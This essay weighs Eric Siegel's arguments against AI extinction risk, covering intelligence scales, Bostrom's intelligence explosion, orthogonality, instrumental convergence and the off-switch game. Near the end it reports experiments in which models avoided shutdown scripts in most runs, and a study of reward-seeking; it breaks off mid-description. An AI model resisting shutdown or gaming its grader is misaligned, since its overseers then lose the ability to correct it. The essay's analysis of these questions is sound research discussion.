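# Eric Siegel's case against fears of AI superintelligence and human extinction

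## Who is Eric Siegel, and what has he said about AI doom?

Eric Siegel is a machine learning consultant, author and former Columbia University professor who has argued since at least 2019 that AI will not wipe out humanity. He rejects the fear, informally called "AI doom", that people will build a machine far more capable than themselves, lose control of it, and die out or lose their future. He argues that this fear and much of the excitement about AI come from the mistaken belief that each technical advance brings machines closer to human intelligence.

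Siegel often claims together that superintelligence is not coming, that machines will stay under human control, and that talk of superintelligence does harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone could agree that companies waste money on AI hype and still think a dangerous machine is possible, or expect superintelligence to take a century and still doubt that anyone would control it when it came.

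The best-known defenders of the opposite view include Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped develop the neural network methods used in current AI systems, joined them publicly in 2023.

### Career and business interests

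Siegel entered machine learning in the early 1990s as a doctoral student at Columbia, where he spent six years on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. He recalls in *AI is a Big Fat Lie* (2019) that he first taught the university's machine learning course in 1997. He also taught its graduate AI course.

In 2003 he moved to San Francisco to sell companies on the methods he had been teaching. In *A Brief History of Why Machine Learning Projects Stall*, his preface to *The AI Playbook*, he writes that the phrase "machine learning" kept getting him thrown out of offices, so he started using a newer one, "predictive analytics". According to Siegel's 2022 CV, he founded the conference series Predictive Analytics World in 2009. He now runs it as Machine Learning Week and puts its total attendance at 18,000.

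His first book, *Predictive Analytics* (2013), explained to general readers how the algorithms work. *The AI Playbook* (2024) is about the many machine learning projects whose models are never deployed in an organisation's operations. In the preface, Siegel blames what he calls the ML Fallacy, the assumption that because the algorithms work, the models they produce are valuable in themselves. He developed the book's method during a year as a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. He also writes for Forbes, edits the Machine Learning Times and hosts a podcast called The Dr. Data Show. He is co-founder and chief executive of Gooder AI, whose software estimates what predictive models are worth to a business.

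These activities give him a stake in part of what he argues. When Siegel told executives in 2026 to rank predictive projects at least as high as most generative ones, he was recommending the field in which he sells courses, conference places and software. In another 2026 article, *Hybrid AI Emerges To Tame LLMs*, three of his corporate examples (NextGen Healthcare, Salesforce and HP) came from talks at his own conference. But he also has an interest in generative AI. The Apple page for his podcast, *The Dr. Data Show with Eric Siegel*, advertises a Generative AI Applications Summit that he founded, and he reports in the Machine Learning Times that predictive and generative projects took roughly equal shares of his May 2026 conference programme. His business bears mainly on his advice about where companies should spend, and gives him little obvious reason to be biased about human extinction.

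### What the terms mean

In machine learning (ML), a computer improves at a task by finding patterns in data. Siegel said in an interview with Five Books that it "learns from data to predict". A card company, for example, can feed an algorithm millions of past payments, each labeled honest or fraudulent. The algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until the model separates the two kinds well, and the company then uses the model to score each new payment.

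Predictive AI scores individual cases in this way to guide decisions about them. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which learns to write from enormous amounts of text. Siegel treats predictive and generative AI as uses of the same underlying technology. His terminology has changed over the years. In 2019 he used "machine learning" for the whole field, but in the preface to *The AI Playbook* he uses "ML" to mean predictive AI.

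Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that AI threatens human existence, but their preference between predictive and generative AI is the opposite of Siegel's. In a review of their book *AI Snake Oil*, Collins (2026) reports that they think poorly of predictive AI and are much more positive about generative AI. Doubting AI doom therefore doesn't commit anyone to Siegel's view of which technology deserves the money.

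Siegel uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean software capable of any intellectual task that humans can do. He holds that "AI" has no other defensible meaning, and in *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies* (2023) he argues against the alternatives. He considers "intelligence demonstrated by machines" circular. Defining AI as a list of techniques fails, in his view, because using one of them does not make a system intelligent. The Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, depends on how easily people are fooled, which changes as they learn. Defining AI by hard tasks also fails, because a task stops seeming to need intelligence once a computer can do it, as happened with chess.

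AGI can at least be tested in principle. Siegel imagines a benchmark of a million tasks, including email requests to an assistant, instructions to a warehouse robot, and a one-paragraph brief to run a Fortune 500 company at a profit. His complaint that "intelligence" is a vague word is fair, but it is a weaker argument against the fear of AI, because a machine could do great damage whether or not anyone agreed to call it intelligent.

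Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual abilities. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of Siegel's articles since 2023 are about putting predictive AI to work in companies, and those that attack AI hype mostly target AGI. If AGI is out of reach, superintelligence presumably is too, but arguing that AGI is far off doesn't establish that it would be safe.

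### A record of his statements

The Machine Learning Times reprints Siegel's articles weeks or months after they first appear, so a reprint's date is a poor guide to when he made an argument. The articles below are in order of first publication.

- January 2019: Big Think and the data science site KDnuggets published *AI is a Big Fat Lie*, which Siegel based on an episode of The Dr. Data Show. He called the robot apocalypse "a ghost story" and said that the idea of machines rising up of their own volition "holds no merit".
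- 2 June 2023: in *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies*, for Harvard Business Review, he urged companies to call their projects "ML" and drop the label "AI". Nobody knows if or when AGI could be achieved, he wrote, and overselling would bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding.
- 10 April 2024: Elon Musk had just predicted AGI within a year or two. Siegel answered in Forbes with *Elon Musk Predicts Artificial General Intelligence In 2 Years*, whose full title goes on to call the prediction hype.
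- July 2024: also in Forbes, he attacked what he calls the Great AI Myth, the belief that technology is moving along one scale of intelligence toward and past the human level.
- Early 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a language model that rivalled American ones at much lower cost. In *Panic Over DeepSeek Exposes AI's Weak Foundation On Hype*, Siegel called the claim that AGI is near "baseless" and put the burden of proof on those who make it.
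- By early April 2026: in a Forbes article on what he calls the AI paradox, he argued that generative AI, for all its humanlike qualities, has less potential for autonomy than predictive AI.
- First half of 2026: *Incoherent AGI Hype Spurs An Industrywide Pivot To Hybrid AI* took the case against AGI into a recommendation. Hybrid AI is his term for generative AI paired with a predictive model that flags risky outputs for human review.
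- First half of 2026: in *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, he discussed a paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues, who propose building specialised systems that learn to beat humans at one task at a time. Siegel judged the paper "a net positive" but disliked the words "superhuman" and "intelligence" in its new term.
- May 2026: *Hybrid AI Emerges To Tame LLMs* described companies that already use the hybrid approach, and criticised "autonomous agent euphoria".

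Siegel's autumn 2026 writing is about predictive AI. The "new book" of that season is a paperback of *The AI Playbook*, which the publisher scheduled for 27 October with a second preface, "Predictive AI Thrives, Despite Generative AI Stealing the Spotlight". The Machine Learning Times also lists two Forbes articles on a product called Jev, one of them titled "Jev Fever: Predictive AI Is Superhot Again". *The rise and fall of Jev hype* (Ewerlöf, 2026) describes Jev as a general-purpose classifier that users don't need to train on much data.

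He has publicly changed his mind about computers' fluency with language, but not about AGI. In 2019 he wrote that there was "no known roadmap" to fluency for computers, because no labelled data exists for talking like a person. In the DeepSeek article he said he had never expected to see anything like LLMs in his lifetime, and that they had left him "slackjawed and gobsmacked".

Siegel's later writing largely leaves out extinction. His 2019 essay addresses it by name, but the Harvard Business Review article, the DeepSeek article and the 2026 articles on LeCun's proposal and on hybrid AI do not discuss it. They cover whether businesses should believe in AGI and what they should buy.

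### The two public warnings of 2023

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two short documents brought AI doom into ordinary political debate.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. The letter covers propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as extinction. Russell, Bengio and Musk signed it. Hinton, who was still working at Google, did not sign, and later explained that he had not wanted to criticise the company in public before he left.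 The letter's first footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released the second document on 30 May. The signatories declared in a single sentence, without proposing a particular policy, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Bill Gates signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

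Siegel's Harvard Business Review article came out three days later and mentions neither document. He had very likely finished writing it before the extinction statement appeared, so little can be inferred from that omission, but the pause letter had been in the news for two months. The DeepSeek article and the 2026 pieces on LeCun's proposal and hybrid AI don't mention either document. Siegel's comments about hype in those pieces are aimed at company executives, investors and software vendors, and are not a reply to Hinton or Bengio.

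### Were the believers experts?

One of Siegel's arguments in 2019 was that the prominent people sounding the alarm, including Gates and Musk, were not machine learning experts. By contrast, he noted, "this naysayer" had taught the graduate AI course at Columbia.

This described Gates and Musk accurately, but it left out Russell, who had been warning about superintelligent machines in print since 2014. Few people have taught AI to more students. The objection has been wrong since 2023, because Hinton and Bengio are now known for such warnings too, though Siegel could not have counted them in January 2019. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with LeCun for their work on deep neural networks, the same advance that Siegel praises in his essay as uncanny.

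A narrower version of the argument holds up. Fame and business success are not evidence about what software will do, so Musk's worry alone gives a reader no reason to worry about AI. A forecast of extinction also depends on how fast the field will move over twenty years and how governments and companies will behave, and Hinton can't work out either from knowing how a neural network learns. Experts also disagree. LeCun, who has the same award as Hinton, has repeatedly dismissed the danger. A list of eminent signatories therefore shows that the fear is not a layman's confusion, but it doesn't settle whether the fear is justified.

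The same standard applies to Siegel. If teaching a graduate course at Columbia is a reason to listen to a sceptic, then a Turing Award is a stronger reason to listen to Hinton and Bengio. If credentials can't settle the question, neither can his remark about Gates and Musk. His better argument is his account of how machine learning works, starting with his denial that intelligence is a single scale that machines are climbing.

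## Does better machine learning lead to superintelligence?

Siegel thinks not. He accepts that machine learning has improved enormously, but says that it has improved at particular tasks, and he sees no route from there to a machine that can do everything. His argument is spread over the 2019 essay, the Harvard Business Review article and an article for Forbes, *The Great AI Myth* (2024). Put together, it has four steps:

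1. Machine learning improves only where people can measure success, which usually means where they have labelled data.
2. "Intelligence" has no objective measure, so engineers cannot aim at it.
3. People who expect superintelligence, such as Bostrom, assume a single scale of intelligence that runs from a mouse to a human and beyond.
4. No such scale exists, so doing better at particular tasks is not a step toward AGI.

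Siegel argues that the progress so far gives no reason to expect AGI, but he makes two concessions. He allows that AGI is measurable in principle, by his imagined benchmark of 1,000,000 tasks. In an interview with Fast Company, *Today's AI won't radically transform society, but it's already reshaping business*, he also said he did not mean that a machine could never, in theory, be as capable as a human, only that the job is far more unwieldy than people think.

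In the 2024 article, Siegel also describes three fallacies. The "single solution fallacy", a term from the machine learning executive Richard Heimann, is the hope that one invention could take over all human problem-solving, so that nobody needs to work on poverty or climate change separately. The "sci-fi AI fallacy" is taking the science fiction that came true as evidence that the rest will. Siegel's iPhone reminds him of *Star Trek*, but he doesn't expect teleportation. The "intelligence spectrum fallacy" is the belief that making software better makes it smarter and therefore closer to AGI.

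Only the intelligence spectrum fallacy is very relevant to whether superintelligence is coming. The other two fallacies explain why people might want to believe in it, and Bostrom doesn't argue from science fiction. Siegel also mentions a 2023 survey in which AI researchers collectively gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. He calls such expectations unfounded, but the survey shows that they extend well beyond company marketing.

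### Labels that nobody has to write

In the 2019 essay, Siegel applied the first step to language. He saw no way for a computer to learn "talking like a person" without labelled data for it.

Self-supervised learning solves this problem by taking the labels from the text itself. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The bank refused the loan because the applicant had no income." The model receives everything up to "no" and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The label is the next word in the document, "income". The algorithm adjusts the model so that "income" gets a slightly higher probability, then moves on to the next word. A text of *n* words supplies *n* − 1 examples in this way, so a large collection of ordinary writing supplies billions without anyone labeling them by hand. Real systems work with fragments of words, called tokens. Training reduces the average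 of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook requires some knowledge of chemistry, so a model trained this way learns much more than grammar. OpenAI had released its first GPT model, trained by this method, seven months before Siegel's essay appeared. He was right that nobody had labelled conversation by hand, but he wrongly thought this was necessary. In his 2026 article on LeCun's proposal, which the Machine Learning Times reprinted, he mentions that LLMs learn by self-supervision.

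Developers can also measure progress without hand-made labels. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same body of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The average prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This error measures how well models predict code, not how intelligent they are, but it is the kind of objective score that Siegel says machine learning needs.

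In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one (for instance, by running the code it wrote or checking its proof), and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model no longer depends on human examples of the right answer, so its performance is not limited to the human level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about systems that learn by playing against themselves.

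Siegel's first step holds in a weaker form. Machine learning needs some signal of success, and it advances fastest where that signal is easy to obtain and reliable, as in mathematics and programming. Running a company well for ten years gives a slow and noisy signal. Progress is therefore likely to be uneven, but this doesn't give much reason to think it will stop at the tasks people have labelled.

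### Can engineers aim at intelligence?

"If you can't define it, you can't build it", Siegel wrote in his Harvard Business Review article. He argued that engineers need to know how close they are to a goal, and that they can't know this when the goal is intelligence.

The history of language models counts against this, because it shows that training for a well-defined target can produce abilities that nobody defined. Their builders trained them to predict the next word, and the resulting systems could also translate, summarise and write software. Evolution also produced human intelligence without a definition of it.

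Siegel's million-task benchmark is also hard to reconcile with the second step. If passing it would count as AGI, engineers have a goal, however distant, and the discussion no longer needs the word "intelligence". He seems to have become less comfortable with this idea over time. In 2023 he called AGI a measurable goal, at least in principle. In *The AI Paradox*, published in Forbes, he calls it "still unmeasurable" and asks how anyone could show, without a real trial, that a machine could manage a big firm over the long term or give a child a complete education. That is a fair practical objection, but it shows that AGI would be hard to certify, not that it would be hard to build.

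### One scale or many?

Bostrom has indeed illustrated machine progress with a line that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a human and onward. Siegel answers with a remark of LeCun's, that intelligence "is not a scalar quantity", meaning that no single number captures it. LeCun is right, as a small invented example shows. Suppose that a human and a machine get these scores out of 100:

| Task | Human | Machine |
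|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 95 | 10 |
| Comforting a child | 90 | 30 |
| Writing software | 60 | 90 |
| Finding security flaws | 40 | 95 |
| Designing AI experiments | 55 | 85 |

Neither the human nor the machine is simply more intelligent. The human has the higher average, 68 against 62, but only if all five tasks count equally, and leaving out laundry would reverse the order. The machine leads on software, security and AI research, the tasks that confer the most power, so its low laundry score is little reassurance about how much it could change the world.

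A machine could be called superintelligent without a single scale of intelligence if it scored much higher than humans on almost every task. It would then have the higher overall score under any sensible weighting of the tasks.

Real models show the same unevenness. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A combined index is still useful because scores in different subjects tend to rise together from one generation of models to the next.

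That tendency counts against Siegel's fourth step. His 2024 article quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said that expecting progress on narrow tasks to add up to intelligence is like building a ladder to the moon. The comparison fits language models less well than chess programs, which got better only at chess. Training one language model on more text has improved its translation, programming and mathematics together. Such gains don't guarantee AGI, but they are some evidence of progress toward it if, as Siegel says, AGI means being able to do everything humans can.

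Siegel's position is also more extreme than scepticism requires. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams defends a scepticism that accepts the direction of AI progress but disputes how fast and how far it will go. Siegel denies even the direction, writing in 2026 that "we are not even making concrete headway" toward AGI. Williams points out that forecasters with excellent records have been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. However, an olympiad is a narrow test, and underestimating progress there doesn't make every bold forecast right.

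### Bostrom's intelligence explosion

Bostrom's reason for expecting machines to race past the human level goes back to Irving John Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make. Designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of this process as a ratio:

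*dI/dt* = *O* / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *dI/dt* is how fast it rises. *O*, which he calls optimization power, is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. *R*, or recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve.

While people do the research, *O* depends on staff and budgets. Once the system does most of the research, *O* grows with *I*. If *O* grows in proportion to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, growth is faster still. But if *R* rises as quickly as *I*, progress is steady. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which of these cases is realistic, which can't be determined from the equation.

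The feedback in the equation depends on only one ability, skill at AI research. Using one letter for intelligence makes the equation look like a perfect example of the Great AI Myth, but the mathematics is the same if *I* stands for that skill alone. The explosion therefore doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Getting from an AI that is brilliant at AI research to a machine that beats people at nearly everything does require a further assumption. That assumption is plausible for work done on computers, because AI research aims to build systems that learn new tasks, but it is weaker for skills that depend on slow experiments or better robots.

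Some of this feedback may have begun. Williams reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. METR thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that it expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than the growth in code and experiments. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's researchers were running a record number of experiments each but also had much more computing power, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the agents.

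### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In their 2026 paper on specialisation, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues share Siegel's dislike of AGI as a goal. They argue that humans are not general at all, and feel general because they can't see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is perhaps the best chess player in history, yet it is not hard to write a program that plays much better.

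The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Success is measured by how quickly the system learns something new. The authors expect specialized systems to do best, partly because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. In their example, an AI that folds proteins should not also have to fold laundry.

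The theorem is less of an obstacle to AGI than it sounds. It covers every conceivable problem, including countless patternless ones that nobody wants solved. A machine could also outdo people at everything they do without beating the best possible specialist in each field. The paper also acknowledges that some existing models send different queries to different specialised parts of themselves, so a single product can contain many specialists.

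Siegel liked the paper because he read it as a return to narrow AI, which takes on one valuable task at a time. He thought "adaptable" was the best word in the new term because it draws attention to something measurable. He recalled reaching a similar view of human skills in 1991, before starting his doctorate.

But SAI is in one way a more ambitious goal than AGI, because it has to be able to surpass humans at any task they can do, not just match them. Learning the tasks one at a time makes little difference if the learning is quick, since the owner could train one copy for AI research and another for finding security flaws. Siegel can reply that he was praising a research programme, not predicting its success, and he did object to the word "superhuman". Still, if he thinks the goal is feasible, he can't also dismiss machines that outperform people at every task as science fiction.

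There is already some evidence on speed of learning. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model works out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, which is roughly the quality that Siegel singled out for praise. In the launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The software company MindStudio says the ARC Prize team does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

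### Autonomy as a yardstick

In *The AI Paradox*, Siegel gives up on measuring intelligence and proposes measuring autonomy instead, meaning how much work a system can do without human involvement. He ranks predictive AI above generative AI by this standard. Banks use predictive AI to approve card payments, and websites use it to choose advertisements, without anyone checking each decision. A company that uses generative AI to write code or give strategic advice generally needs someone to review every output.

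Autonomy is a much better measure than intelligence, but it has to account for the size of the task. A thermostat works for years without supervision, and a fraud model makes millions of unsupervised decisions, but each of those decisions is just one score in a process that people designed. An agent that writes a whole program and needs one correction has arguably done more on its own than either.

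In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then found the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's "time horizon". For o3, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2025, it was about 110 minutes. According to Williams, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Success half the time is far too unreliable for a bank to skip the review, so a longer horizon doesn't remove the need for a reviewer, but it does mean that Siegel's preferred quantity is rising quickly.

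Goldfeder and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it can keep rising. They cite LeCun's formula for the chance that a language model's answer is entirely right, (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *e* is the chance of an error at each word and *n* is the number of words. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer would be right about 37% of the time and a 5,000-word answer less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that neither the model nor anyone else corrects them. The second assumption doesn't hold for agents that test their own work.

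Mathematics shows how much difference correction makes. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independently written checkers accepted it and two other tools confirmed that it proved the right statement.

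Nobody did or could review each of Claude's outputs. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians know the theorem is true but do not yet understand why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide for human readers. It still relies on thirteen steps that it does not prove, although the Lean version proves them.

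Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so the proof is not an example of full autonomy. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are closer to what Siegel means by autonomy, and they come from the kind of AI that he says needs a person at each step.

Evidence from ordinary research is mixed. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents finish tasks inside the company without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It was 79% for monitoring training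 runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Most of the longer tasks still needed a person or failed, which fits Siegel's description of the present. But the rates for both task lengths at least doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody is making headway.

Epoch AI's results are the best recent evidence on Siegel's side. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. They explain that ordinary benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. The leaders in that October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. For the November round, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra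 at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index. No program can check a research plan the way Lean checks a proof, so a company would still be wise to follow Siegel's advice and have someone read what the model produces for such work.

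## Would a superintelligent machine stay under human control?

Siegel argued in 2019 that a superintelligent machine, if one could be built, would stay under human control. He imagined a machine that wipes out humanity as a side effect of making rubber chickens, and said that a machine that could end humanity by accident would be a "really stupid superintelligence". He added that machines don't rise up of their own accord, and that when one makes a mistake, "we take the system offline and fix it". He made an exception for catastrophes designed by human cyber attackers.

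### Can a superintelligence be stupid?

The rubber chickens stand in for the paper clips in Bostrom's best-known example. On Bostrom's view, the machine that makes them has not made a mistake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Such skill helps with any goal, so Bostrom concludes that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because ability and goals vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. A highly intelligent machine might do nothing but calculate the digits of pi. It could know that people want to live and use that knowledge only to predict what they would do.

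Siegel uses "stupid" to mean both failing to understand what people want and failing to act on it. A con artist understands his victims very well but doesn't act on what they want, so the contradiction disappears once the two meanings are separated. But Bostrom notes that his thesis describes what is logically possible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build the chicken machine.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people will lose control of a superintelligence needs general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. If the premises use different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow. The objection has some force, because a machine with the full range of human abilities could presumably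 ask whether a goal such as making rubber chickens was worth pursuing. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This seems right, since a machine that could plan better than any human could take control without reflecting on its goal.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more practical objection. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Nobody had to spell out every exception, because the model had learned from its training text what people normally mean. This is Siegel's objection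 with better evidence. But a good answer in conversation shows only that a model understands the rule, and Bostrom never doubted that a clever machine would understand it.

### Reasons to resist

Siegel is right that machines don't spontaneously rise up, and nobody in this debate expects a fraud model to start wanting freedom. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, even without a desire for freedom. He calls this instrumental convergence. His examples include staying in operation, keeping one's present goal, and acquiring technology and resources. Even a machine built to make just 32 paper clips could go on gathering resources afterward to check and recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued.

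Thorstad answers that an agent can find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To argue from instrumental convergence to extinction, Bostrom's side has to show that machines would seek power to a catastrophic degree and that none of their other goals would restrain them. Thorstad finds no example of faulty training that comes close to this. Many of the known cases involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing program that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests.

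The bank example assumes an agent with scruples, though, and developers would have to instil those in a machine. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, so it is more useful for judging the machine that Bostrom fears than today's chatbots.

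### The off switch

Siegel's remedy dates back at least to a 1951 radio talk, in which Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell doubts that this would work, because a machine that is certain its job is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Even if it places no value on survival itself, it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

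Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and a fourth co-author turned this into a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a planned action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, so that the human can switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's expected results are:

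- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for an informed human to decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone. But that incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty, as the following figures show. The last column gives the result of waiting if the human chooses wrongly one time in twenty.

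| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the human never errs, the robot's gain from waiting for the human's decision, compared with its best alternative, shrinks from 6 to 2 to 0.2 as the robot becomes more certain, and reaches zero once it is certain. With a fallible human, a robot that is 99% sure does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of an action's value has a reason to bypass the human unless the human decides perfectly. Bypassing the human would sometimes be right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

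Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. But too much uncertainty would make them useless, and the model makes generous assumptions. It assumes that the robot already aims at the human's good, which the chicken machine does not, and that the human understands the plan and knows what is at stake. It also assumes that waiting has no drawbacks, that the robot makes only one decision, and that it can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch.

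Relaxing these assumptions weakens the result. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the machine might mishear the human's answer, or follow a decision rule under which more information is not always worth having. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that when the machine knows things the human doesn't, its best strategy sometimes includes avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. This casts doubt on Siegel's remedy, since a superintelligence would know a great deal that its operators didn't.

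### How current models behave

Neth also cautions that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these games. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real systems resist shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far, according to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three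 leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that a machine would be uncontrollable, because nothing important was at stake in the test and clear instructions mostly worked. He adds that an urgent shutdown request would warn a machine that something is wrong, giving it a reason to obey if it cared about people. A machine that sometimes disobeys people would not necessarily kill them.

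Other experiments are less comforting and suggest that good behaviour can depend on what a model expects to be rewarded for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader, which automatically scores a model's work in training, rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

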